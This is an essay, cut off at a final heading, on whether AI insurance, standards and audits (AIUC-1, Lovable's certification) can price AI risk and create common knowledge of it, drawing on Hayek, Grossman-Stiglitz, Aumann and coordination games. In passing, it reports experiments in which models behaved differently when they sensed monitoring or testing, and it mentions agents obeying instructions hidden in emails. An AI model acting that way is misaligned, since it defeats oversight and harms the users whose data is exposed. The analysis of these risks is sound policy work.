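# Market incentives for safe AI development: can insurance premiums and other prices create common knowledge of AI risk?

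## The claim that markets can make AI development both safe and fast

Market incentives for AI safety let a company that builds or sells artificial intelligence (AI) earn more or pay less when its systems are less likely to do harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several such proposals, including tax incentives for safety work and markets for private regulation. Insurance is the version that companies have begun to sell. An insurer agrees to cover a customer's possible losses in return for a premium, and charging careful companies lower premiums would give them a financial reason to be careful.

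*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that several start-ups, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, are competing to offer AI cover or to help established insurers price it. Some people in the industry think that, besides compensating victims, a well-designed insurance market would push AI developers to be safe without slowing them down, and that its prices would show everybody how large the risks are.

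### Kvist's version

Rune Kvist has made the most ambitious version of the claim. He is chief executive of AIUC, a San Francisco firm that Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes as certifying and insuring AI agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a company's code, without a person approving each step. Kvist was previously the first product hire at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

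In an interview for Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist listed among his core beliefs that "Market mechanisms, construed properly, can create incentives for secure and fast AI progress." He does not spell out what "construed properly" requires, but his examples suggest he thinks not every market would create these incentives. He cites the credit rating agency Moody's in 2008 as proof that private companies can fail at governance. He also praises the scholar Gillian Hadfield for the idea of "regulatory markets", in which private bodies compete to set standards, conduct audits and price risk while government supplies oversight and liability rules.

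Kvist names the economist Friedrich Hayek as an influence and credits him with showing that scattered knowledge and price signals adapt to change faster than bureaucratic planning. He thinks regulation writes yesterday's knowledge into law, which is a serious defect when the technology changes as quickly as AI does. He uses the phrase "common knowledge" a few lines later, when discussing Florence Nightingale, who made the causes of disease in hospitals visible and so changed how people ran them. Kvist hopes that "using price mechanisms to create common knowledge about risks" can shape AI in a similar way. In the strict sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Kvist doesn't define the phrase and may mean something looser.

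Kvist also argues that AI development can move fast without cutting corners on safety, and says that "security powers progress". His evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. Researchers developed it to make models easier to control, and it helped make ChatGPT useful enough for a mass public. He adds that banks and hospitals will not deploy agents at scale until someone trustworthy vouches for them. He also says that a bad enough accident would lead courts and voters to shut down AI progress, as he believes happened to nuclear power for a generation after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

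### The cycle of insurance, standards and audits

In July 2025 Kvist and AIUC's other founders, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, set out how this is supposed to work in an essay called "Underwriting Superintelligence". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. According to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), they compared the present moment to walking a tightrope, with a unilateral slowdown by the West among the dangers. They propose a cycle of insurance, standards and audits. Kvist and Dattani later explained at length how the cycle works on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in an episode also called *Underwriting Superintelligence*.

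A standard is a written list of what a careful company does. AIUC has published one for AI agents, AIUC-1, which contained 51 requirements by August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*), ranging from password handling to human oversight. Insurers need such a list because otherwise they have no agreed way to tell a good risk from a bad one. An underwriter can ask a company which requirements it meets and adjust the premium accordingly.

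But any company can say that it meets a standard, so audits are needed to check. Under AIUC's scheme, outside auditors examine a company's safeguards, AIUC runs its own technical tests, and AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. The tests are largely red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to see how it fails. Kvist says that in the first round some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time, and that after repairs the failure rate often drops by 90%. A 25% rate would then fall to 2.5%. Certified companies must repeat the tests every quarter because their products change and attackers find new methods.

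The audits also help insurers set prices. Nobody has decades of claims data on AI agents, so insurers can't rely much on their usual method of pricing from past losses. Dattani proposes using red-teaming results instead. The tests indicate how often an agent fails and in what way, and insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can estimate the expected loss. Dattani also suggests contracts that fix a payment in advance, such as $1 million if the agent does a specified thing it should never do, so that nobody has to wait for a court to settle the damage.

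Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a reason to fund the other two parts, standards and audits, and to make them stricter. Their customers have a reason to comply because they want cover, preferably cheap cover. Dattani argues that insurers will also avoid needless strictness, because they grow only if their customers do, and requirements that cost a lot but prevent few losses would drive customers away.

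The same motive is meant to keep the certifier honest. Developers pay AIUC for certification, much as bond issuers paid rating agencies before 2008, and this may tempt AIUC to be lenient. Kvist replies that Moody's had only its reputation at stake. AIUC plans to work as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies for insurers who carry the risk. Its pay would depend on how profitable the policies are, so it would earn much less, or nothing, after large losses.

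Demand from the companies that buy AI products starts the cycle. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that a small vendor needs insurance to win contracts from large firms, and needs the right safeguards to get insurance. The coding platform Lovable is a recent example. Most of its users have no technical training and build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In August 2026 it became the first such platform certified under AIUC-1, and customers who use the certified agent are insured through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors jointly take on large or unusual risks. Stan reports that the announcement was aimed at corporate purchasing departments.

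Kvist and his colleagues cite precedents from older industries, especially Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company of 1752 and the crash tests that car insurers paid for after the Second World War.

### Who is making the argument

AIUC, the company behind the essay, sells what the essay recommends. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported AIUC's public launch in July 2025, with $15 million from investors and an offer of standards, audits and liability cover. Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's note, puts a later funding round at $40 million. AIUC disclosed "a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance" in its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

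Cosmos Ventures, which is linked to the publisher of Kvist's interview, and Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, both back AIUC. Cristian Trout, who has written the most detailed scholarly case for insurance as a regulator of AI, is a research fellow at AIUC, but the company did not fund that research.

Others also support versions of the idea. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in the AI policy magazine AI Frontiers, proposes mandatory insurance to give the bodies that certify AI systems a reason to be strict. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls for governments to license independent verifiers so that insurers can price AI risk with less guesswork.

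### How insurance works

Kvist gave The Star the example of a retailer whose website chatbot misinforms customers about returns. The retailer, as the policyholder, pays the insurer a premium, usually once a year, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the chatbot's mistake causes the retailer a loss that the policy covers, the retailer files a claim and the insurer pays.

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people. In one of Goldman's examples, an AI sales agent exposes customers' personal information. Those customers may sue the company that used the agent, and a liability policy would pay the damages.

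Before issuing a policy, an insurer decides whether to cover the risk, on what terms and at what price, a process called underwriting. An underwriter assessing a medical chatbot might read the red-teaming report, find that the bot sometimes invents dosages, and refuse to cover it until the developer adds a filter that checks answers against a reliable source.

Insurance policies limit how much the insurer will pay. If a coding agent wipes a client's records and a court awards $8 million against a vendor with a $5 million limit, the insurer pays $5 million and the vendor owes the other $3 million. A vendor without $3 million is judgment-proof for that part of the damage, meaning it cannot pay, so the prospect of owing the money does little to make it careful.

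Policies also have exclusions, clauses that remove a named risk from coverage. Afroze notes in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that AIG and W.R. Berkley, two large American insurers, are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard corporate insurance. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the insurer may turn out to have covered it for no extra premium. Kvist thinks this is the usual situation today.

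Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers. If an insurer has 200 policyholders whose AI agents all run on the same model, one fault in that model could cause a correlated loss, with 200 claims in a week. The insurer can pay a reinsurer part of its premium income to cover losses above an agreed sum.

Insurance has two old problems. The first is moral hazard, which means that people have less incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A vendor whose insurer pays for data leaks has less reason to spend another month testing its agent. Insurers counter this by making policyholders pay the first part of each loss, charging riskier customers more, monitoring customers, and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. For Trout, the central question about insurance as a form of regulation is whether these measures outweigh the harm from moral hazard. When they do, there is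 less harm with insurance than there would have been without it, which Trout calls a "net regulatory effect".

Adverse selection arises when insurers cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. Labenz remarks that many AI applications began as weekend projects with no protections. Suppose one of these has expected losses of $90,000 a year and a careful competitor has expected losses of $10,000. An insurer that cannot distinguish them might charge each $50,000. The careful company then leaves because the premium is far above its expected losses, and the insurer collects $50,000 from a remaining customer it expects to cost $90,000.

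### The argument in six premises

The claim combines several statements, any of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Prices gather dispersed knowledge. Engineers, auditors, claims handlers and customers each know something about how AI systems fail, and a market draws what they know into a single figure. Kvist takes this thought from Hayek.

2. The result becomes common knowledge. Developers, their customers and public officials all see the price, and each of them knows that the others see it.

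3. Premiums track real risk. A more dangerous system costs more to insure because it is more dangerous. Kvist argues that every hospital or bank that deploys AI already makes a private guess at the risk, and that insurers will guess better. He, Trout and Dattani concede that sophisticated risk models for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, do not yet exist.

4. Premiums change developers' conduct. Companies adopt safeguards to get cover or to get it more cheaply. Kvist and Dattani expect this to work first among companies that build applications on other firms' models, since few of these are rich enough to guarantee their own products, and later among the frontier developers themselves.

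5. Safer conduct also speeds progress. Customers buy sooner from companies they trust, and the industry avoids the kind of accident that would bring it to a halt.

6. All this holds for the risks that matter most. Kvist describes a ladder on which insurers start with losses in the millions and climb, as their confidence grows, to tens of billions, with government carrying whatever lies above a cap. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, a group that includes Kvist and Dattani, judge that policy limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the whole industry coordinates. For the worst cases, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, they call for purpose-built instruments.

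The fourth premise does not depend on the second, because a premium that only the insurer and the developer see could still make the developer more careful. The claim about speed depends on the fifth. If the sixth is false, the rest of the argument could still hold for errors such as a chatbot misquoting a returns policy.

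## Hayek on prices as carriers of dispersed knowledge

The idea that prices gather scattered knowledge comes from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), which argued against economists who thought a central board could run an economy if it had the data and could solve the equations. Hayek granted that the equations had solutions but objected that nobody ever has the data. Knowledge of supplies, skills and needs is spread across many people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict one another. An economist who begins by treating all of it as "given" to one mind has assumed the problem away.

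Ludwig von Mises had started the dispute twenty-five years earlier by claiming that a complex economy could not do without prices. Hayek notes with some pleasure that the socialist economist Oskar Lange had since promised Mises a statue in the halls of the future Central Planning Board.

### The man on the spot

Hayek separates scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. Almost everyone, however, has some knowledge of circumstances that nobody else has. His examples include a shipper who makes a living from half-empty cargo steamers and an estate agent who deals in temporary opportunities. He thinks knowing of an idle machine is as useful as knowing of a better production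 technique.

A central planner cannot collect this kind of knowledge because it would have to arrive as statistics, which add together things that differ in place, quality and much else. A ministry's table might show 400 tonnes of tin in a region without showing that half of it is the wrong grade, which a local manufacturer needs to know. The figures also go out of date. Hayek holds that economic problems arise only because things change, and that goods keep flowing because one supplier steps in at once when another fails to deliver.

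Hayek concludes that decisions must rest with "the man on the spot". This man knows his own workshop very well but hardly knows the rest of the economy, and he still has to fit his plans to everyone else's. Hayek argues that he needs to know very little about the rest to do this, only how much harder or easier it has become to get the things he uses, compared with other things.

### The tin example

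Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The few firms that know about it directly bid for the tin they want, and the price rises, say from $20 to $26 a kilo. A can maker on another continent sees only the new price and starts coating its cans more thinly. A solder maker switches to a different metal, which raises that metal's price, so its users look for substitutes too. Anyone who can supply more tin now has a reason to do so. The change spreads through tin, its substitutes, the substitutes of those substitutes, and everything people make from any of them.

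In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because of a new demand or a lost supply, and he writes that "it is very significant that it does not matter" which. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, as they should, though no one orders them to and perhaps only a handful know the reason. He compares them to an engineer who watches a few dials.

Hayek does not claim that the adjustment is perfect. He says prices do this job less well as they become more rigid, although some of the pressure that would have changed the price then changes the other terms of the contract instead.

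The economist Vernon Smith later drew a testable prediction from Hayek's work and called it the "Hayek hypothesis". It holds that people who would gain from a trade can manage to make it even when information is scattered and buyers and sellers do not take the price as fixed. *Markets as economizers of information* (Al-Ubaydli and Boettke, 2012) examined the hypothesis using field experiments. The hypothesis does not address whether a price can serve as a forecast, a question economists took up separately with stock markets in mind.

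### Prices that reveal what traders know

Hayek described what prices do but had no model of how a price comes to reflect what people know. Sanford Grossman supplied one in 1976 in "On the Efficiency of Competitive Stock Markets Where Trades Have Diverse Information". In his model, each trader has a rough private estimate of what a share will pay and buys more of it when the estimate is high. The price that balances buying and selling therefore depends on all the estimates. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, Grossman showed that this price gives each trader better information than their own estimate.

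Suppose 100 traders each estimate the value of a share with a typical error of $10, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their estimates has a typical error of $10 divided by the square root of 100, or $1. If the price reflects that average, a person who has done no research can look up the price and know the value ten times more precisely than any of the traders could alone.

This makes Hayek's claim exact, but a trader who can read the average of everyone's estimates from the price has no use for a private estimate, and will stop making one if it costs money. If all traders stop, there are no estimates left for the price to reflect.

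### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

Grossman and Stiglitz modeled this difficulty mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). They could prove their conclusions only for one detailed case, in which all traders share a particular attitude to risk and the uncertain quantities follow bell curves. A simpler numerical example is enough to show the paradox.

Suppose a share will be worth either $80 or $120 next month, with equal odds, and a $5 report reveals which. If nobody buys the report, the share trades at $100. Someone who then buys the report can make $20 by buying one share if the news is good or selling one short if it is bad, which leaves $15 after paying for the report. But suppose the trades of people who buy the report move the price straight to $120 when the news is good. They then make nothing from trading and lose the $5, while anyone watching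 the price learns the same news for free. Each of them would do better to stop buying the report, but once they all stop, the price returns to $100 and the report is worth $20 again, so the market has no equilibrium.

Grossman and Stiglitz solve this problem with noise, meaning price movements unrelated to the share's value. For example, a pension fund might buy shares because it has new contributions to invest. Onlookers then can't tell whether good news or the pension fund raised the price, so those who paid for the report keep an advantage. More people buy the report until the price averages $5 below the share's true value, which is just enough to cover the cost of the research.

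In the full model, the return on a risky asset has a part that traders can learn at a cost *c* and a part that nobody can learn. Traders buy the information until those who pay and those who don't are equally well off. As long as some traders pay and others do not, this gives

ρ² = 1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / *n*

Here ρ² measures how closely the price follows the learnable part, and a value of 1 means the price reveals that part completely. The traders' risk aversion is *a*, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If *n* is 1 and *a* times *c* is 0.1, then ρ² is about 0.78. Doubling *c*, the cost of information, lowers ρ² to 0.51. At three and a half times the original cost, nobody buys the information, so the price reveals nothing.

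The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel exactly in this model. More noise hides the informed traders better, but that makes research more profitable and draws more people into it. The paradox returns, however, when there is no noise.

Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests that shared standards and cheap tests should make insurance premiums more informative, because they lower the cost of finding out how dangerous an AI system is. In their model, there is also little trade when information is very cheap, because everyone then believes the same thing. This matters less for insurance, because companies buy it to avoid risk and would still want it even if they and the insurer agreed on the odds.

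The free-rider problem does carry over to insurance. Suppose a vendor's expected losses are either $10,000 or $90,000 a year, and an insurer would have to spend $20,000 testing the vendor's agent to find out which. The insurer runs the test, learns that the agent is safe, and quotes $30,000 to cover the test and the expected loss. A rival who sees the quote can infer that the agent passed, because the quote would have been $110,000 if it had failed. The rival then offers $15,000 and takes the customer.

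Insurers can protect themselves from free riders by keeping their quotes private, but then only the people who see the price learn from it, and Kvist wants everyone to learn from it. Alternatively, the vendor can pay for the test, as AIUC's customers do when they pay for certification. That solves the free-rider problem, but it means the examined company pays its examiner.

### A price for tin and a price for risk

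People soon notice a wrong price for tin because they buy tin to use it. Sellers run out if the price is too low, and unsold metal piles up if it is too high. An insurance premium is a forecast of losses that may not happen for years, and an error in it can go unnoticed for just as long. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and its insurer charges as if the chance were 0.5%. The true probability of ten years without a disaster is about 90%, while the insurer's estimate is about 95%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence about which figure was right. Meanwhile, the insurer that charges too little looks profitable and wins customers.

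Dow and Gorton (1997), in *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency*, draw a related distinction between the prices of goods, which allocate resources directly, and the prices at which investors trade existing shares. Share prices don't allocate resources directly because managers decide how much a company invests, and they need a reason to act on the information in the share price. An insurance premium is a forecast, like a share price, but it also affects developers directly because those that buy cover pay more for a riskier agent. A developer that buys no cover can ignore the premium.

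A defender of the analogy can argue that the difference is one of degree, which seems right for small, frequent losses. Merchants store tin when they expect a shortage, so the tin price contains forecasts too. Many AI losses are also not rare. An insurer that covers thousands of customer-service bots will see claims over misquoted refund policies every month, and can correct its prices as the claims come in. Red-teaming provides further evidence before any losses occur. The argument is much weaker for disasters, because a test can show that an agent is capable of a disastrous act without showing how often it will be in a position to commit one.

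Insurance premiums adjust more slowly than commodity prices. The tin price can change by the minute, but an insurer usually fixes a premium for a year, so a company that switches off a safeguard in February may pay the old price until the following January. When Kvist told Cosmos Institute that standards and insurance markets process information about risk "in real-time", the comparison was with regulation, and a premium that changes every year still adjusts faster than a law that takes several years to amend. New applicants get a new price at once. AIUC also repeats its tests every quarter, and an insurer whose contract allows it could demand a repair in the middle of the year. This would be an example of Hayek's point that the other terms of a contract can adjust while the price stays fixed.

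### When the reader needs to know why

The can maker uses less tin when the price rises, whatever made it scarce. A software vendor whose insurance premium has doubled needs to know why, because the same increase could have several causes and the right response depends on which. If the vendor's AI agent leaks data, the vendor should fix the agent. If the fault lies in the underlying model, it should consider changing supplier. Courts may have started to award larger damages. Or the insurer may be short of capital, in which case AI has become no more dangerous and the vendor should look for another insurer.

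Grossman saw that his result differed from Hayek's on this point. He wrote that when prices are noisy, some traders badly want to know why a price is unusually high, and that "It is not enough for traders to observe only prices."

Hayek's account is still partly right, because a vendor can respond to expensive cover without knowing why it is expensive. It can use its agent in fewer places, much as the can maker uses less tin. If the premium is roughly accurate, that is a sensible way to decide how much AI to use, but it doesn't help anyone build a safer agent. For that, the vendor needs a report on what went wrong in the tests, or a list of safeguards and the discount for each. An insurer can provide both, but then the vendor learns what to do from the report or the list, and the premium gives it a reason to read them.

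In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) starts from Hayek's view of prices and asks what happens when AI agents do much of the trading. To learn something from a price, people need some idea of how other people's information got into it. A trader who sees a bond's price fall can infer what the sellers probably know. The trader can't do this if the sellers are AI systems whose decisions no human can interpret. The price may still contain the information, but even an expert could not extract it.

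Brunnermeier presents this as a bad scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks. He is writing about traded securities, but his argument applies to insurance to the extent that insurers use opaque models to set premiums. Unlike bond investors, insurance customers can ask an underwriter to explain the price, but the explanation may not help much if the underwriter relied on a model's score.

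### Knowledge that stays inside AI companies

In Hayek's examples, people reveal what they know by acting on it. A shipper who knows of a half-empty steamer profits only by offering the space to somebody, and a firm with a new use for tin has to buy tin. Insurance can instead reward people for hiding what they know. A company that knows its AI agent sometimes deletes customers' files does best, at least for a while, by buying plenty of cover and keeping quiet. Developers also have other reasons for silence, since internal test results and records of near misses could help a competitor or a lawyer suing them.

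Insurers can test a product themselves, require applicants to answer questions, and refuse to pay a customer who lied. Careful companies also have a reason to volunteer information. If an insurer that can't tell vendors apart charges each of them $50,000, a vendor with expected losses of $10,000 could save up to $40,000 by proving how safe it is. Once the safest vendors have done this, the average risk among the rest is higher, so their premium rises and the next safest have a reason to do the same. Eventually, an insurer could treat a vendor's failure to offer proof as a sign of high risk.

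That chain of disclosure depends on the insurer knowing what to ask for and being able to check the evidence. It also depends on the company wanting insurance. A small vendor that needs a policy to win a contract will fill in the questionnaire, but a frontier developer rich enough to pay for its own losses can go without insurance and skip the questionnaire. Frontier developers have most of the knowledge that matters for the largest risks.

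Some of the knowledge about AI risk does not exist yet. Brunnermeier points out that engineers can record what happens inside an AI model's neural network but may still be unable to explain reliably what caused a complex decision. He also cites controlled experiments in which some models behaved differently when they picked up cues that someone was monitoring or testing them. Hayek was concerned with facts that somebody already knows. If a developer has no idea how often its own model will misbehave, prices can't convey that information, and somebody will have to do the research. Insurers might pay for that research because they want to avoid claims, which is a reasonable argument for insurance but a different one from Hayek's.

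### Standards written by committee

A list such as AIUC-1, with its 51 requirements, fits poorly with an argument borrowed from Hayek. Its drafters decide in advance what a careful company does, and one list has to cover both a medical chatbot and a coding agent, just as one column in the ministry's table had to cover every grade of tin. Hayek saw competition as planning by many separate people. He called delegating that planning to organised industries a halfway house between central planning and competition that "few like when they see it", and equated it with monopoly.

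The danger is that prices could merely reflect the committee's opinion. If twenty insurers give a 5% discount for a safeguard because the same standard recommends it, they have all copied one judgement, so their agreement is no evidence that the safeguard works.

Defenders of standards can fairly answer with Hayek's concession about experts, because much of what belongs in a standard is general knowledge. An attack that fools one agent often fools others, and it would be wasteful for every company to discover this separately. Insurers also don't have to follow a standard forever. They can stop rewarding a requirement if they notice that it makes no difference to claims, and rival bodies can publish rival standards, as they would in Hadfield's regulatory markets. Insurers have more reason than a committee to correct a bad standard, because they lose money on claims, whereas a committee can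 be wrong for years with little consequence to itself. But this answer depends on insurers actually competing and having enough claims to learn from, and the market for AI cover still has too few claims.

Someone must also choose the experts. Connecticut has passed an AI law with a pilot scheme under which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five private verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not shield it completely. AI Frontiers warns that under schemes of this kind, developers would typically choose which approved verifier to hire and pay its fee. They could therefore look for a lenient one, whereas a can maker has no comparable way to choose the market price of tin.

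## Common knowledge and whether a price can create it

Kvist's hope for "common knowledge about risks" depends on insurance prices being as visible as the market price of tin, which anyone can look up. Common knowledge matters most in coordination problems, where each person's best choice depends on what others will do. Kvist told Cosmos Institute that his main influences were thinkers who worked out how markets can solve these problems.

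### Dispersed, mutual and common knowledge

Suppose one engineer knows that an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in emails, and another knows that the agent can open customers' files. Together they know enough to predict a data leak, but neither can predict it alone. This is an example of the dispersed knowledge that Hayek wrote about.

Now suppose five companies have each discovered the leak privately. The leak is mutual knowledge, because all five know about it, but each may believe it is the only one that knows. If a researcher then describes the leak on stage with all five companies in the front row, it becomes common knowledge, because each company can see that the others have heard it too.

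An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them only what they already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with three diners at a picnic, two of whom have barbecue sauce on their faces. They can see one another's faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, then keeps ringing a bell until the messy diners wipe their faces. All three already knew that someone was messy, because each could see a messy face. Nobody wipes their face at the first ring. Each messy diner then realizes that their own face must be messy, because otherwise the other messy diner would have seen no sauce and wiped their face at the first ring. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, they could not have learned anything from the fact that nobody moved at the first.

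The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*. Nobody can think through infinitely many levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows", so Lewis looked for a short list of conditions that would generate them all. First, an event must occur that everyone has reason to believe occurred. Second, the event must give everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it occurred. Third, it must give everyone reason to believe the fact in question. Finally, people must share the same background information and standards of reasoning, and know that they do. A price on a public screen easily meets the first two conditions, but it is much less certain that the price gives everyone reason to believe the same thing about risk.

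Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because what people believe in common may be false. A premium could be common knowledge in his sense even if it were much too low.

*Agreeing to disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically, in terms of the situations that each person cannot rule out. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that someone cannot rule out, in every situation that someone could not rule out if they were in one of those, and so on. For example, a developer with a high quote may be unable to rule out that its rival has no quote, and a rival with no quote could not rule out that the risk is low. The danger is then not common knowledge, even if both companies have high quotes, because the chain reaches a situation in which the risk is low.

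### When a public figure brings beliefs together

Aumann used this definition to prove that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot "agree to disagree." They may each receive different private information and update on it, but if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

A market price reveals at best some combination of people's probabilities, not each person's own. *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics* (McKelvey and Page, 1983; final version 1986) extended the theorem to this case. It proved that for a certain class of statistics, common knowledge of the statistic alone is enough to make everyone's probabilities equal. If the possible information is finite, people can reach this point in rounds: somebody announces the statistic, everyone revises their estimate, and somebody announces the new statistic.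 After a finite number of rounds, nobody has anything left to learn. The paper names market prices as one application.

Suppose two underwriters each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI agent has a serious fault. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The agent passes both tests, but each underwriter sees only their own result and privately lowers their estimate to 20%. An industry body then announces that their average estimate is 20%. This matches the estimate each already had, so each can work out that the other's is also 20% and that the agent must have passed the other test too. Two passes bring the chance of a fault down to about 6%. The next announced average is 6%, and the estimates stop changing.

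Whether the underwriters come to agree depends on which statistic is announced. Customers who compare similar policies tend to buy the cheapest, so a competitive insurance market may produce a figure closer to the lowest estimate than to the average. Suppose the agent fails the first test and passes the second, which leaves the underwriters' estimates at 80% and 20%, and the industry body announces only the lower figure. The first underwriter infers that the agent passed the other test and revises its estimate to 50%. The second learns nothing, because its own 20% would have been the lowest figure whatever the other test had shown. The lowest estimate is still 20%, so repeating the announcement changes nothing, and the underwriters can go on disagreeing indefinitely even though both see the same public figure.

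Bergin (2001), in *Common Knowledge with Monotone Statistics*, warns more generally that common knowledge of an aggregate does not in general make the individual figures in it equal, even if the aggregate rises whenever any one of them rises. Premiums also include the insurer's expenses and cost of capital, so an outsider who doesn't know these amounts cannot work out the insurer's estimate of the risk from the premium.

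People also reason less well than the theory requires. In McKelvey and Page's (1990) experiment, reported in *Public and Private Information*, participants received private information, acted on it, saw an aggregate statistic, and acted again. The theory roughly predicted their behaviour, but they learned less from the statistic than perfect reasoners would have and never fully pooled what they knew.

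The assumption of shared starting probabilities is the hardest to defend for AI. It implies that people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. But two researchers can read the same test report and still disagree about whether an AI agent is likely to cause a disaster, because they began with different ideas of how such disasters happen.

### Two companies deciding whether to release

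A price may not need to create full agreement about risk. Two companies that each have a powerful new model might need only enough shared information to act together. Suppose that if the models are dangerous, the payoffs are as follows, with company A's payoff first.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will delay with probability *p*, then delaying is worth 3*p* to A, and releasing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Delaying is at least as good as releasing when *p* is one half or more. We assume that if the models are safe, each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does.

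Suppose an insurer tests A's model and sends A a very high quote, which convinces A that both models are dangerous. The quote is private, and A does not know whether B has asked for one. A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has a similar quote, and expects B to release otherwise. Even if B would certainly delay after seeing a high quote, delaying is worth 1.2 to A and releasing is worth 1.4, so A releases. If B also has a high quote and reasons the same way, both companies release models that both know to be dangerous.

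Now suppose the insurer publishes its rate. Both companies see it, and each knows that the other has seen it. If A expects B to delay, A gets 3 by delaying and 2 by releasing, so A does better to delay, and the same holds for B. But if each expects the other to release, releasing is still the better choice for both. The published rate makes cooperation possible, but each company still needs a reason to expect the other to delay, such as an earlier agreement to do so whenever the rate passes a certain level.

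Private quotes can also be enough to make companies delay if they expect one another to have them. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B has a high quote and will act on it, delaying is worth 2.7 to A and releasing is worth 1.9. A rule requiring every frontier developer to obtain a quote might therefore have much of the same effect as a published rate, provided that everyone knows about the rule and the insurers usually reach the same conclusion.

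A price for risk does not show whether a rival is willing to delay, and knowing that can matter as much as knowing the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Chwe's model of revolts, which works equally well for delays. Suppose four developers are each willing to delay, but only if at least three of the four do, and they stand in a ring where each knows only the views of its two neighbours. Each developer knows that three are willing, including itself, which is enough. But the first developer doesn't know the views of the third. If the third were unwilling, the second would know of only two willing developers and would release. The first developer cannot rule this out, so it releases, and the others do the same for the same reason. If any three of them talk directly to one another, those three delay, because they then have common knowledge of their willingness without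 any public announcement.

### When almost common knowledge fails

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used his "electronic mail game" to show why exchanging even many messages can fail to achieve nearly the same thing. His reasoning applies directly to the two companies' release decision.

Suppose the models are more likely to be safe than dangerous, and only A learns which they are. If they are dangerous, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Each company then looks at how many messages its own computer sent and decides what to do.

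If B has received nothing, the models are probably safe, so B releases. Suppose A knows of the danger and has sent one message but received no reply. Either A's message failed, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and B's reply failed, which had a 0.99% chance. The first is slightly more likely, so A thinks there is just over a 50% chance that B knows nothing and will release, and A releases too. B faces the same problem if its reply goes unanswered. It knows about the danger, but it thinks A probably didn't receive the reply and will therefore release, so B releases too. The argument repeats at every later step, so perfectly logical companies would release even after a hundred messages had arrived.

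*Faulty Communication* showed that the result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. Real managers would probably not follow the argument through a hundred steps, and many would delay after a few confirmations.

The failure also depends on how the information travels. In *Coordination in an Email Game Without "Almost Common Knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate with only mutual knowledge if messages are reliable enough. Suppose an insurer sends the same warning to both companies, and each copy has a 1% chance of getting lost. A company that receives the warning thinks there is a 99% chance that the other has it too. If it expects the other to act on the warning, it can safely delay. Kvist may therefore not need strict common knowledge, only a source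 that nearly everyone checks and expects the others to check.

Shared knowledge does not help if the incentives are wrong. Suppose a company that releases alone gets 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the first product on the market wins most of the customers. Releasing is now worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from delaying. Even if both companies know everything about the danger, the payoffs and each other, they will release and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by delaying.

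A premium of more than 1 on any company that releases would make delaying the better choice again, whatever the other company did. It would do this by making release more expensive, not by creating common knowledge, so it would work just as well if only the company paying it could see it.

### How visible insurance prices are

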